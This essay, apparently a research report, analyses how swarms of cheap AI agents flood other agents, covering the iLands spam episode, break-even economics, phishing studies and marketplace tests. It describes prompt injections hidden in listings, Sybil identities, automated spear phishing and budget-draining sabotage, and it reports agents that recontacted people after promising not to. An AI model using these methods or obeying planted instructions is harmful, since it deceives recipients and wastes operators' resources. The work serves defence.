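# Defending AI agents against floods of cheap adversarial agents

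## How cheap agents came to compete for other agents' attention

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, messages or payments to pursue a task for its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. Operators use agents to sort mail, compare products, book travel and haggle over prices, all of which require the agent to read text from strangers. Some of those strangers are now agents too. A flood occurs when these agents, because sending is cheap, send more messages, offers or listings than the receiving agent can examine carefully.

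Email spam and the fake accounts that social networks have fought for years are earlier forms of this problem. With agents, a sender no longer has to choose between one careful letter and a million identical ones, because a model can research and write each letter separately for very little money. The reader may also be a machine, whose limits differ from a person's.

### What reading costs a machine

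An agent runs in a loop. As Hon (2026) describes it in *Dan, stop encouraging it*, a controlling program gives the model some starting instructions, the model produces text that can include commands, and the program runs those commands and feeds the results back. The cycle repeats until some condition stops it. The commands can include sending an email or starting more agents.

The model reads and writes everything in the loop as tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. Providers bill for both reading and writing by the token. The model can take only a fixed amount of text into account at one time, called its context window, and the operator's instructions, the agent's notes on its task and the incoming mail all have to share it.

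An agent's attention is its limited budget of tokens, context, time and money for examining what arrives. One sales email that an agent sent to a software founder in August 2026 was about 145 words long, or roughly 200 tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, an agent could skim a thousand such emails for about $1. But the agent can't judge much by skimming. If it also follows the links, looks up each sender and checks the claims, it might use 10,000 tokens per email, or ten million tokens and $50 for the thousand. It would probably have to work through them in portions while its operator waits.

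Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone places text in the material so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A model receives both its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as text, and can mistake one for the other. If an email says to forward last month's invoices to a new address, a human assistant would find it odd, but an agent with access to the invoices might forward them.

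### The iLands episode

Unsolicited mail from agents began as a curiosity. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in AI Village, a project that gives several models computers and a shared goal, had been told to do random acts of kindness. They sent thank-you notes to the programmer Rob Pike and an educational non-profit, which the developer Simon Willison described as spam. Two months later, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, received a letter about one of his papers from an agent running on Claude Sonnet. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* opens with this encounter.

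The volume came with iLands, a platform that the startup PawLogic launched in late July 2026. Its users create agents with lasting identities and memories. According to PawLogic's own release, *iLands launches* (2026), the agents can accept or reject jobs, hire one another, negotiate with human clients and keep what they earn. Kgomo notes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that, according to the iLands documentation, agents can also have their own email addresses, research the public web and contact people outside the platform, if their permissions allow it.

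PawLogic built the platform so that agents needed income. Reasoning, sending messages and using tools all use up an agent's tokens, and an agent that runs out goes dormant, though it keeps its history and holdings. During a three-week trial before the launch, some agents formed a mutual-aid group that pooled tokens to rescue members close to dormancy. Codega (2026) reports in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* that the founder gave an exchange rate of 1,000 tokens to the dollar. At that rate, an iLands token looks more like a platform credit than the unit in which model providers bill.

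Customers inside iLands were scarce, so agents wrote to strangers. Jay, the founder of the database tool DB Pro, mentioned his product in a Hacker News thread on 18 August and soon had two emails from agents, one of them from iLands. The iLands agent offered him a brief on his competitors for $20 within 48 hours. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, he admits that he could not fault the targeting. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists stranger offers: a fact-check for $20, a report of small errors in out-of-print maps, descriptions of street-view images, a paid explanation of what an AI agent is, and a service that watches exposed surveillance cameras and describes what happened. Codega's site, which covers tabletop games, received a pitch for a five-page adventure at 2,500 tokens, or $2.50. The adventure had no statistics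 for its monsters. A staff member who did not know the sender was an agent still wrote back to refuse, and the agent logged the refusal in its public diary.

Some letters appealed to pity. Futurism's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026) describes one from an agent named Yun, whose profile picture seemed to show a child. Yun wrote that every action drained its token budget and that its listing had received no orders in 26 days. Futurism's staff counted more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. Hon's correspondent, 18 days old, also reported no sales. A few letters can't represent the whole platform, but they suggest that senders often made no profit.

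Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Nearly all opened with a reference to his research, and most asked for money. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, reported over a dozen in three days in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), with a typical price of about $25. The same article also mentions half a dozen in two days, and a post by Smith (2026) on the social network Mastodon mentions four in three hours. An iLands agent pointed out these varying figures in Favour's *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*. The agent has an interest in the matter, but its point about the count is fair. These tallies come from people with public addresses who were annoyed enough to publish, so they are weak evidence about the average inbox. Kgomo likewise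 cautions that an estimate of scale would need delivery records over a defined period.

The founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo. Tang said the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but conceded that the burden on recipients was just as real. By mid-September iLands had added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed could stop mail from the whole platform. Three further measures were still under review: limits on how often agents send, controls to stop repeat contact, and a check to keep several agents from writing to the same person. The report by the Russian trade site SecurityLab, *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (2026), gives reason to want the controls on repeat contact. It describes agents that promised not to write again without a reply and then did, and a bot that tried 19 times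 to register on a Mastodon server.

Tang's explanation is plausible. SecurityLab saw a figure of more than 70,000 active agents on the platform on 16 September. If Sebo's 40 emails came from 40 different agents, only about one agent in 1,750 had to choose him that week. Each could have sent a single polite email and never followed up. In that case, a check across agents would have helped him, but a limit on each agent's sending would not.

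But most of the recipients were people, and many of the senders disclosed in the subject line or the text that they were AI. The case is evidence of how much outreach cheap agents can produce, but it is not a proven attack on other agents.

AI agents are starting to read messages on people's behalf. AgentMail's *Show HN* announced a service that lets an agent open its own inbox, and listed as a benefit that AI would process mail nobody wants to read. In the residential experiment described in Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, agents negotiated with each other before a proposed introduction reached the people concerned. Casad's *Ready for the Slopfest?* cites reports that *Time* magazine serves AI bots a separate version of its website with advertisements only they can see. Jay expects sales agents to end up writing to inbox agents, with humans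 paying for the tokens on both sides.

### Congestion, selling and sabotage

It helps to distinguish three kinds of flood by what the senders want. In honest congestion, every message is sincere and possibly useful, but there are too many of them. In nuisance selling, the senders want a sale and don't much care whether the recipient wanted to hear from them. In deliberate manipulation or sabotage, the senders try to distort the receiving agent's judgement or stop it from working at all.

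| | In an inbox | In a marketplace | In a negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest congestion** | Hundreds of suitable candidates' agents apply for one job within an hour | Every shop with a fitting bicycle answers one request for offers | Forty genuine buyers' agents open talks over one flat |
| **Nuisance selling** | Agents pitch research that nobody requested | A seller lists one product under dozens of slightly different descriptions | A supplier's agent reopens a settled deal with one small extra after another |
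| **Manipulation or sabotage** | Senders hide prompt injections in mail, or pad it to run up the reader's bill | One seller poses as many shops to make a high price look normal | A buyer sends in decoy bidders with low offers, or stalls the talks past a deadline |

Most of iLands belongs in the middle row. The AI Village letters are closer to the top row, because the agents had nothing to sell.

The bottom row has older cases with human targets. In May 2023 spammers registered accounts on Mastodon servers in bulk and used them to send private messages about a fictitious cryptocurrency credit. They worked from more than 1,500 internet addresses, and on one server sign-ups jumped from about three a minute to 900, according to Krebs on Security (2023). By July 2025 the forum moderator Kyle Kingsbury was dealing with a suspected automated campaign that was harder to spot. In a passage that Willison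 quotes, Kingsbury describes how it used a language model to assess a Mastodon server, write an account application plausible enough to deceive the moderators, and then post links promoting a company's market reports. Kingsbury argues in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* that moderators cannot reliably refuse such applications without also turning away real people in search of a community.

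Evidence of sabotage against agents themselves comes mainly from the laboratory. In Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. The researchers acted sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. They documented agents that could no longer serve anyone, consumed resources without limit, or were open to impersonation. The study was exploratory and reports eleven cases, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

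The three kinds are hard to tell apart on arrival. DSHR's Blog (2026) relays an example from scientific publishing, where Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used an OpenAI writing tool to write up an experiment he had never performed. To an editor with a full queue, such a manuscript looks much like a sincere one until somebody checks it, and checking is the part that takes the most work. Kgomo observes something similar about Christopher, the iLands agent that wrote to him. It made a specific criticism of his publishing tool, so he had to think about whether the criticism was right, which takes longer than rejecting a clumsy pitch.

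### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what resources the defender has. In the threat model that fits these cases, there are many senders, each with a low cost per message. They may all belong to one operator or to thousands of unconnected operators. They can write fluent, tailored text and try again after a refusal. They cannot break into the receiving agent's computer or alter its model. They can only send text through channels open to them, but that text can include prompt injections.

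A single receiving agent has a stronger model and better tools than any of the senders, but its reading budget is fixed. If the budget is *B* tokens a day and examining one message takes *r* tokens, the agent can examine at most *B*/*r* messages a day, however good its judgement. With *B* at two million and *r* at 10,000, that is 200 messages. If 1,000 arrive in a day and the agent picks at random, a message that matters has a one in five chance of a careful reading. If the senders double their output, the chance falls to one in ten. A better model judges the 200 messages more accurately but doesn't increase their number, and since better models tend to cost more per token, the same money may pay for fewer readings.

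The operator also can't simply block messages from strangers. An agent that shops or negotiates is useful because strangers can bring it offers, often in forms that nobody planned for. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) considers this free-form communication essential for agents to handle varied tasks, but also a way for swarms to coordinate attacks in which each move can look harmless on its own.

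The last assumption is that the receiving agent cannot reliably tell who is behind each sender. An agent's email to the security expert Bruce Schneier, reproduced in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), illustrates this directly. According to the agent, somebody had given it a server, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn the money into $10, on condition that it did not borrow its operator's identity or claim to be human. By its own account, it set up a working email identity without buying a domain or supplying a card or phone number, and mail servers accepted six of its seven messages. It also got into a task market for AI agents using only a cryptographic key it had generated thirty seconds earlier.

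This agent disclosed that it was a machine, as it had been told to. Another could use the same route to open a hundred identities and present them as a hundred unrelated customers. That would be a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent ones to gain influence, reputation or access. Even without any pretence, one person can run a great many agents, as people did on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A recipient who sees only the messages can't reliably tell whether they come from many operators or one.

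## When flooding pays the sender

A sender motivated by money will keep sending as long as the average message earns more than it costs. A message earns money only if the receiving agent reads it and the agent or its operator then does what the sender wants, such as buying a report or accepting a price. If *q* is the chance that the agent reads the message, *r* is the chance that the agent or its operator then complies, and *v* is the sender's gain each time that happens, the average message earns *q* × *r* × *v*. (In the threat model above, *r* was a number of tokens. From here on it is the chance of compliance.)

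Producing a message costs *c*, mostly for the tokens that go into looking up the recipient and writing the text. The recipient or a platform may charge a fee, *f*. The sender also needs an identity to send from, such as an email address or an account, which costs *k* to set up and lasts for *m* messages before somebody blocks it. Over the life of that identity the sender earns *m* × *q* × *r* × *v* and spends *m* × (*c* + *f*) + *k*. Dividing both amounts by *m* gives the break-even condition. Flooding pays when

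*q* × *r* × *v* > *c* + *f* + *k*/*m*

This describes the average message, but a sender with an unblocked address has already spent *k*, so the next message costs only *c* + *f*.

Suppose an agent sells a report by email for $20, about the price of many offers from iLands, and the whole price is profit before email costs. Recipients read half of its emails, and one reader in a thousand buys. Each email costs $0.002 to write, there is no fee, and new identities are free. The average email then brings in 0.5 × 0.001 × $20, or $0.01, which is five times its cost. A million emails bring in $10,000 and cost $2,000. If better filtering cuts the share that recipients read to one in twenty, the average email brings in $0.001 and the same million loses $1,000.

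The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Term | In the example | Flooding stops paying at | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance of being read | 0.5 | 0.1 | Selective reading, reputation, mail filters |
| *r*, chance that a reader complies | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Resistance to persuasion |
| *v*, gain from compliance | $20 | $4 | Spending limits, payment firms that turn the sender away |
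| *c*, cost of producing a message | $0.002 | $0.01 | Mostly the price of models, which defenders don't set |
| *f*, fee | $0 | $0.008 | Charges for attention |
| *k*/*m*, identity cost per message | $0 | $0.008 | Accountable identity (raises *k*), blocking by platforms (lowers *m*) |

The amounts in the lower rows are tiny. Charging $1 per identity would stop this seller if platforms blocked each identity within 125 messages. The terms on the left of the inequality are multiplied together, so several weak defences can be as effective as a strong one. Halving *q* alone leaves the seller with a profit, but halving *q*, *r* and *v* together cuts the earnings to an eighth, or $0.00125, and the seller loses money.

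### What email spam earned, and what it cost everyone else

The best historical measurements of these terms come from spam. In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran machines that relayed Storm's orders and changed some of the links, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Over 26 days, the orders they relayed covered almost 350 million pharmacy emails, and 28 people tried to buy something. That puts *q* × *r* at about one in 12 million. The purchases would have come to $2,731.88, or roughly $7.90 per million emails.

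Spammers for hire were charging around $80 per million emails at the time. At that price, the campaign would have cost ten times what it earned, yet Storm kept sending. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay the retail price. New identities were also nearly free for them, since Storm was recruiting an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day. Of the machines that a widely used blacklist added during the study, half were listed within about an hour and a half of starting work, but blocking a sender quickly achieves little when replacing it costs nothing. These results come from one network in one season, and the researchers warned against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

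Spam cost other people far more than it earned, but spammers did not bear that cost, so it did not affect whether they broke even. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised grossed about $200 million worldwide. That is around $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio is probably higher because the cost estimate covers only the United States.

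### Personal letters at the price of bulk mail

Storm's emails were nearly identical, and hardly anyone responded. People have long known that personalized emails do better. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an earlier result in which details from a target's social network raised the success rate of phishing, meaning emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money, from 16% to 72%. But somebody had to find those details and write each email.

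*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 participants, most of whom worked or studied in technical and scientific fields. Each participant received one kind. Of those sent ordinary spam, 12% clicked a link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, and also 54% for emails that an AI tool had researched, written and sent by itself. When the researchers repeated the tool's work by hand for four targets, each email took about 34 minutes, which would cost nearly $20 at the average US wage, compared with about four cents for the tool.

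The researchers then set up a profit condition much like the one above. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, which is the median rate at which clicks turn into sales in legitimate marketing, and that a payoff is worth $136, an industry estimate. With those values an automated email earns about $1.72. It costs four cents for the model and one cent for identity, because a sender has to replace a $1 web domain after roughly 100 emails to stay ahead of spam filters. (That single cent would be enough to put the seller of $20 reports out of business. On the other hand, the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier managed without buying a domain at all.)

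The largest cost in the calculation was one minute of a person's time per automated email, worth 58 cents at US wages. If only 0.6% of clicks pay off, an email earns 44 cents, so that minute turns a profit into a loss. An agent that runs unattended doesn't need the minute. If a platform already offers agents that can find people and write to them, the operator also doesn't need to spend the 260 hours that the researchers estimated for building such a tool.

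The 54% is only a rough guide, because each group had about 25 people, they had signed up for a study, and the researchers sent the emails in small batches to get past spam filters. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than paying a stranger, so an iLands agent asking for $20 should expect a far lower success rate, as the agents that reported weeks without a sale seem to have had. The experiment does support the comparison between groups, in which the automated emails did as well as the experts' and more than four times as well as ordinary spam.

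Costs have kept falling, although the methods differ too much for the figures to be directly comparable. *SpearBot* (2024) generated each email over several rounds of criticism and revision, at a cost of 13 to 15 cents per email. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues spent 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email. They started from public Instagram posts and found that ten posts per person were enough. The emails typically contained only one or two real details about the target, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model made up most of the rest. Readers still found them less suspicious than real phishing emails. Nobody received these emails as actual mail, so the study gives a value for *c* but not for *r*.

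When the average phishing email earns $1.72, cutting the cost of writing it from four cents to a fraction of a cent matters only if there is a good filter. In the 2024 experiment's separate detection test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of phishing emails as suspicious and none of the 18 legitimate ones. If a filter that good had blocked everything it flagged, the average phishing email would have earned about 4.7 cents, slightly less than the five cents it cost. At 0.3 cents for the writing and one cent for the domain, the same email would be profitable again unless the filter stopped more than 99%. This calculation mixes numbers from different studies, so it is only an illustration. But a defence that barely works today can fail next year because models got cheaper, even if no sender finds a way round it.

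When the reader is an agent, *r* may be lower or much higher than for people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that people fall for simulated phishing about 9% to 20% of the time, while AI email agents can fail more than 97% of the time under certain standing operator instructions. The researchers searched for instructions that would produce bad results, so 97% is not the failure rate of an ordinary agent. The result still matters to senders because ten thousand agents with the same model and instructions may share a weakness, while people's weaknesses vary. A sender who finds a shared weakness can expect a high *r* from all of those agents.

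### Why scammers wrote implausible letters

So far *v* has been a fixed amount that the sender receives as soon as the reader complies. In many scams the reader only replies at first, and most of the sender's work comes after that. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why so many scammers name a country known for scams. Of the scam emails in one online catalogue, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune and another 34% named a different West African country, even though a quick search for "Nigeria" would bring up the word "scam". A scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would surely have picked another country.

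Herley answers that the scammer wants replies mainly from people who are likely to pay. The first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes a person's time, and most people who reply will become suspicious before they pay. If a victim yields a net gain *G* and a wasted correspondence costs *C*, then corresponding with everyone who replies is profitable only when the share of victims among them is above *C*/(*G* + *C*). With one victim in a hundred, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. An absurd letter raises the share of victims by driving away people who would reply but not pay.

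Suppose, using invented figures, that a million absurd letters bring 100 replies, and five of those people pay $2,000 each. A million believable letters bring 2,000 replies, and ten of those people pay the same amount. If each failed correspondence costs $20 in labour, the sender makes $8,100 from the absurd letters and loses $19,800 on the believable ones. If an AI agent handles the correspondence and each failure costs 20 cents, the sender makes $9,981 from the absurd letters and $19,602 from the believable ones.

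When conversation is cheap, scammers lose most of their reason to sound implausible. This follows from Herley's model, in which an attacker may as well attack everyone if attacking costs nothing. An agent that has learned to spot scams by their silliness would then be relying on a habit that senders no longer have reason to keep. But this is a prediction from the model, and even the original argument lacks direct evidence. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted which emails scammers sent and had no data on which ones succeeded. Perhaps beginners send the Nigerian letters and rarely earn anything from them.

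Scammers could also have other reasons to keep screening. Herley points out that someone who steals bank passwords still has to recruit people to move the money, and a language model doesn't remove that step. Sceptical recipients may also report the sender. If each sceptic's reply makes the sender's identity more likely to be blocked, *m* falls, and a scammer with a costly identity will again prefer replies only from gullible people.

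Herley also suggested exploiting the scammer's problem by planting decoys, plausible targets who will never pay. In his model, when real victims are already rare, making them ten times rarer reduces the number of people successfully attacked more than a thousandfold at some settings. Agents could play these decoys continuously, but the effect depends on conversations being expensive for the scammer. At 20 cents each, the defender would need a very large number of decoys to cause the same loss, and would have to pay for tokens too.

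### Each sender ignores the others

The break-even test gives a sender who passes it no reason to stop at a thousand messages or a million. The flood eventually slows because the recipient runs out of attention and *q* falls for everyone. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, list congestion among the new frictions that agents bring to markets. In their example, it makes sense for each job applicant to have an agent write tailored cover letters for a hundred jobs, but when all applicants do this, employers pay more to screen them and find it harder to pick the right person.

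Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. "Information Congestion", a 2009 paper by Simon Anderson and André de Palma, models it for advertising, junk mail and telemarketing. In their model, attention is a shared resource, and each sender weighs its own profit against its own cost without counting the attention it takes from other senders.

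A simplified example with the numbers from the $20 report shows the mechanism. The receiving agent from the threat model reads 200 messages a day, picked at random. Each message it reads is worth $0.02 to the sender on average, so all the senders together can earn at most $4 a day from this agent. When 200 messages arrive, the senders earn that $4 and spend 40 cents, and the profit attracts more senders. When 1,000 messages are arriving, one more has a one in five chance of being read, so it earns its sender $0.004 on average and costs $0.002 to send. Because the agent still reads only 200 messages, almost all of that $0.004 comes out of the other senders' earnings.

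The profit runs out at 2,000 messages a day, when *q* has fallen to 0.1 and the senders are spending $4 to earn $4. If cheaper writing halves *c*, the number of messages doubles to 4,000 and *q* drops to 0.05. The senders as a group are no better off, but the receiving agent's operator is worse off because the agent now misses a useful offer 19 times out of 20.

In this simple version, a fee of $0.008 would stop the growth at 400 messages and bring *q* back up to one half. Anderson and de Palma's model includes another effect that favors higher sending costs. Recipients in that model decide how much to read based on the average quality of messages. When sending costs more, senders drop the least valuable messages, the average improves, and recipients may read more of what is left.

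The arithmetic assumes that senders leave when they stop making money, but some may take a while to notice. In the example, one email in 2,000 makes a sale on average, so an agent that spends $4 on 2,000 emails has about a 37% chance of selling nothing, even if its business is profitable on average. Herley makes the same point about scammers with small budgets, who can't tell bad luck from a bad plan. An iLands agent with no orders after 26 days can't tell either. And if new agents keep replacing the ones that run out of tokens, a flood can last a long time without any sender making a profit.

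### Senders who gain from the jam

The condition also assumes that the sender wants an answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* acknowledges that some attackers want disruption instead, but leaves them out of its profit estimates because disruption is hard to price. This omission is serious for floods, because using up someone's attention can be worth money in itself.

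Suppose a supplier's contract, worth $500 to the supplier, renews on Friday unless the customer's agent finds a better offer. A competitor has sent one, and without a flood the agent would certainly read it and switch. The agent can examine 200 messages before the deadline, again chosen at random. If the supplier sends 1,999 messages of plausible junk, the competitor's offer has a one in ten chance of being read. The junk costs about $4, and the supplier's expected gain is $450.

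To cover this case, the left side of the condition needs another term, *j*, for what a message earns by taking up attention:

*q* × *r* × *v* + *j* > *c* + *f* + *k*/*m*

Here *j* is about 22 cents, more than a hundred times the cost of writing the message. The supplier doesn't care whether anybody complies, so *r* can be zero. Training the agent to resist persuasion doesn't deter this sender, and neither does knowing that unsolicited offers almost never lead to a sale.

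Fees and identity costs can still deter the saboteur, but they have to be much higher. A fee of 0.8 cents stops the seller of reports, while stopping this supplier would take more than 22 cents, which honest strangers would also have to pay. There is no natural ceiling on *j*, because it depends on what the attention was worth. If the contract were worth $50,000, the fee would need to exceed $22.

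Leaving a pitch unread is enough to defend against a seller, but against a saboteur the agent also has to reject the message cheaply. At the prices assumed earlier, a full examination costs the operator five cents, or 25 times what the sender spent writing the message. Skimming it costs a tenth of a cent, or half of what the sender spent. The saboteur therefore does best with messages that look as if they deserve a full examination.

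## What a flood does to the agent that receives it

A flood can harm the receiving agent's operator in two ways. It can lead the agent to make worse choices, such as buying from a worse seller than it would have picked from a short list. It can also use up the tokens, time and money that the agent needs for its work, even if the agent believes none of what it reads. Sellers and manipulators profit from bad choices, which raise *q* × *r* for their messages, while saboteurs profit from exhausted budgets through the extra term *j*.

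### More search results, worse purchases

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents do all the buying and selling. Each customer's agent starts with a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It doesn't know which restaurants qualify or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents don't know the customer's budget or preferences, so the agents have to find out by talking to each other.

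Business agents can send order proposals with items and prices. Customer agents can search for businesses and accept a proposal by sending a payment. Both kinds of agent can send text messages and fetch the messages they receive. One version of the market sold Mexican food and another sold building contractors' services. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, up to 100 customers and 300 businesses at a time.

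They scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items, so flautas that usually cost $11 are worth $22 to the customer. Buying them for $10 gives a utility of $12 if the restaurant meets every requirement, but −$10 if it lacks the live music the customer asked for, which is worse than buying nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

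When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches for its request, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare. They then switched to an ordinary keyword search and raised the number of results from 3 to 100, and welfare fell for every model in this test. The table's percentages for three models come from Bansal and colleagues, and the rounded figures for the others come from a post about the project, Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*.

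| Model | Fall in welfare from 3 to 100 results | Messages sent per customer at the higher limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 5 to 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 8% | 5 to 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 21% | over 110 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 44% | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% | 10 to 15 |

Most models contacted a handful of businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted nearly all of them and still lost about a fifth of its welfare, so contacting more businesses did not prevent the loss. GPT-4o's loss was small, but it started from the lowest welfare of the five models, and GPT-4.1 still did better than GPT-4o with 100 results. GPT-5 might have lost less if the researchers had let it reason for longer.

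The extra results in this experiment were ordinary businesses, not attackers, and many lacked something the customer wanted. Because customer agents started every conversation, the experiment is better evidence about a flood of listings than about a flood of incoming messages.

### The first offer usually wins

The researchers also found that agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. In the results Microsoft Research charted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-4o 100%. GPT-4.1 did so least often. When it hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

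Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The figure compares how often first and later proposals won, so it doesn't measure how bad a first proposal could be and still win. But if an agent usually pays before comparing a second offer, that offer's quality can hardly matter.

The order of the search results had much less effect. Given three identical businesses, the leading models chose the first, second and third about equally often. But Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the last one 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% of the time for contractors.

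The researchers suspect that haste and long lists of results make each other worse. An agent with more results starts more conversations with businesses that don't fit the request. These conversations fill its context window and make it more likely that an early proposal comes from a poor match. Suppose an agent writes to 30 restaurants, three of them suitable, and all 30 send proposals, each equally likely to arrive first. The first proposal has only a one in ten chance of coming from a suitable restaurant. An agent that waited for all the replies could choose among three suitable ones.

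This is a hypothesis, and the researchers say the effect may come partly from how they designed the market. The hypothesis also fits some models better than others. GPT-4.1 seemed good at guessing which businesses were worth contacting, while Sonnet 4 often went wrong before any proposal arrived, by writing to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

The previous section assumed that the receiving agent picks messages at random, which gives every sender the same *q*. If the agent instead favours whoever answers first, a sender can raise its chances by answering quickly. A seller with a mediocre product may then gain more from a faster server than from a lower price, and a seller with ten accounts has ten chances to be first. The agent could refuse to pay until it has compared several offers, which is one of the reading rules in the next section.

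### Fake awards and planted instructions

In another set of tests, businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Three of the five tactics are familiar from advertising to people: invented awards and certificates, invented reviews and customer numbers, and false warnings about food poisoning at competing restaurants. The other two were prompt injections. The basic version was a fake system instruction to choose the business. The strong version added a fake emergency and accusations that competitors were responsible for crimes and disease outbreaks.

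Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to any of the manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although the strong injection had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent all their payments to businesses that used prompt injections. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with invented awards or popularity. Qwen3-14B completed too few purchases for us to conclude much from its results.

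Sonnet 4.5 resisted every lie in these tests but still accepted the first proposal more than nine times out of ten. An operator who tests an agent only for resistance to manipulation could therefore miss the weakness that does the most harm in a crowded market.

A flood also gives a manipulator more attempts than the experiment did. If each of 200 descriptions independently had a 1% chance of working, at least one would work about 87% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that sees through one fake award will probably see through the next. But a sender can generate varied bargaining tactics automatically and keep the ones that work.

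### What newer models do

The models in the marketplace date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the marketplace with the newer models. The newer evidence comes from tests that isolate one part of the problem.

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, asked models to find the one correct answer in lists of increasing length. In a diagnosis task using intensive-care records, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Its score with 640 candidates was still far better than random guessing, which would be right about once in 640 tries. The three open models in the same test scored between 0% and 9% with 640 candidates.

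Length alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. When the researchers kept the candidates the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, the accuracy of three open models changed by less than nine percentage points, and sometimes rose. When they added candidates, the models' confidence in the correct answer fell sharply. If this carries over to markets, receiving many plausible offers harms an agent more than receiving a lot of irrelevant text.

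The models also tended to pick candidates near the top of the list. On the diagnosis task with 160 candidates, Llama 3.1 8B gave 81% of its answers from the first fifth. Splitting the list into small groups and having the winners compete raised Llama's accuracy with 160 candidates by roughly 20 percentage points, as did asking several times with the candidates in different orders. Both methods need additional model calls, so an agent can recover some of its judgement, but only by using more of the resources that the flood is already depleting.

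Results from shopping tests are mixed on whether the order of options affects an agent's choice. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, then repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small models picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the content of the offers. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price premium a marketing cue can offset, found a strong bias towards the first option in AI shopping agents.

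Kireyev's models could see all the hotels at once, usually two or three. In the marketplace, an agent with one proposal had to decide whether to wait for others. A model can compare hotels on a page without favoring the first one listed and still accept the first proposal that arrives, so it is an open question whether newer agents do so as readily.

Kireyev also found that models differ widely in what they choose. Given identical options, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the much smaller Phi-4 Mini at $393. A seller who can tell which model an agent runs on could send it the kind of offer that model tends to choose.

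### How a few messages use up a budget

A flood can do its damage with few messages if each one causes enough work. A message can pose a problem that sets off a long stretch of reasoning, or refer to documents that refer to further documents. A tool can fail in a way that leads the agent to try again. The sender pays for writing the message, and the receiving agent's operator pays for all the work the agent does in response. A hostile sender can therefore push a careful examination above the 10,000 tokens assumed earlier.

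The cost also grows faster than the number of steps. At each step, the controlling program usually gives the model the whole history again, including the results of earlier tool calls, and the provider bills for it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the first call contains *P* tokens, each tool result adds *T* tokens and the agent makes *N* model calls, the total input is

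*N* × *P* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

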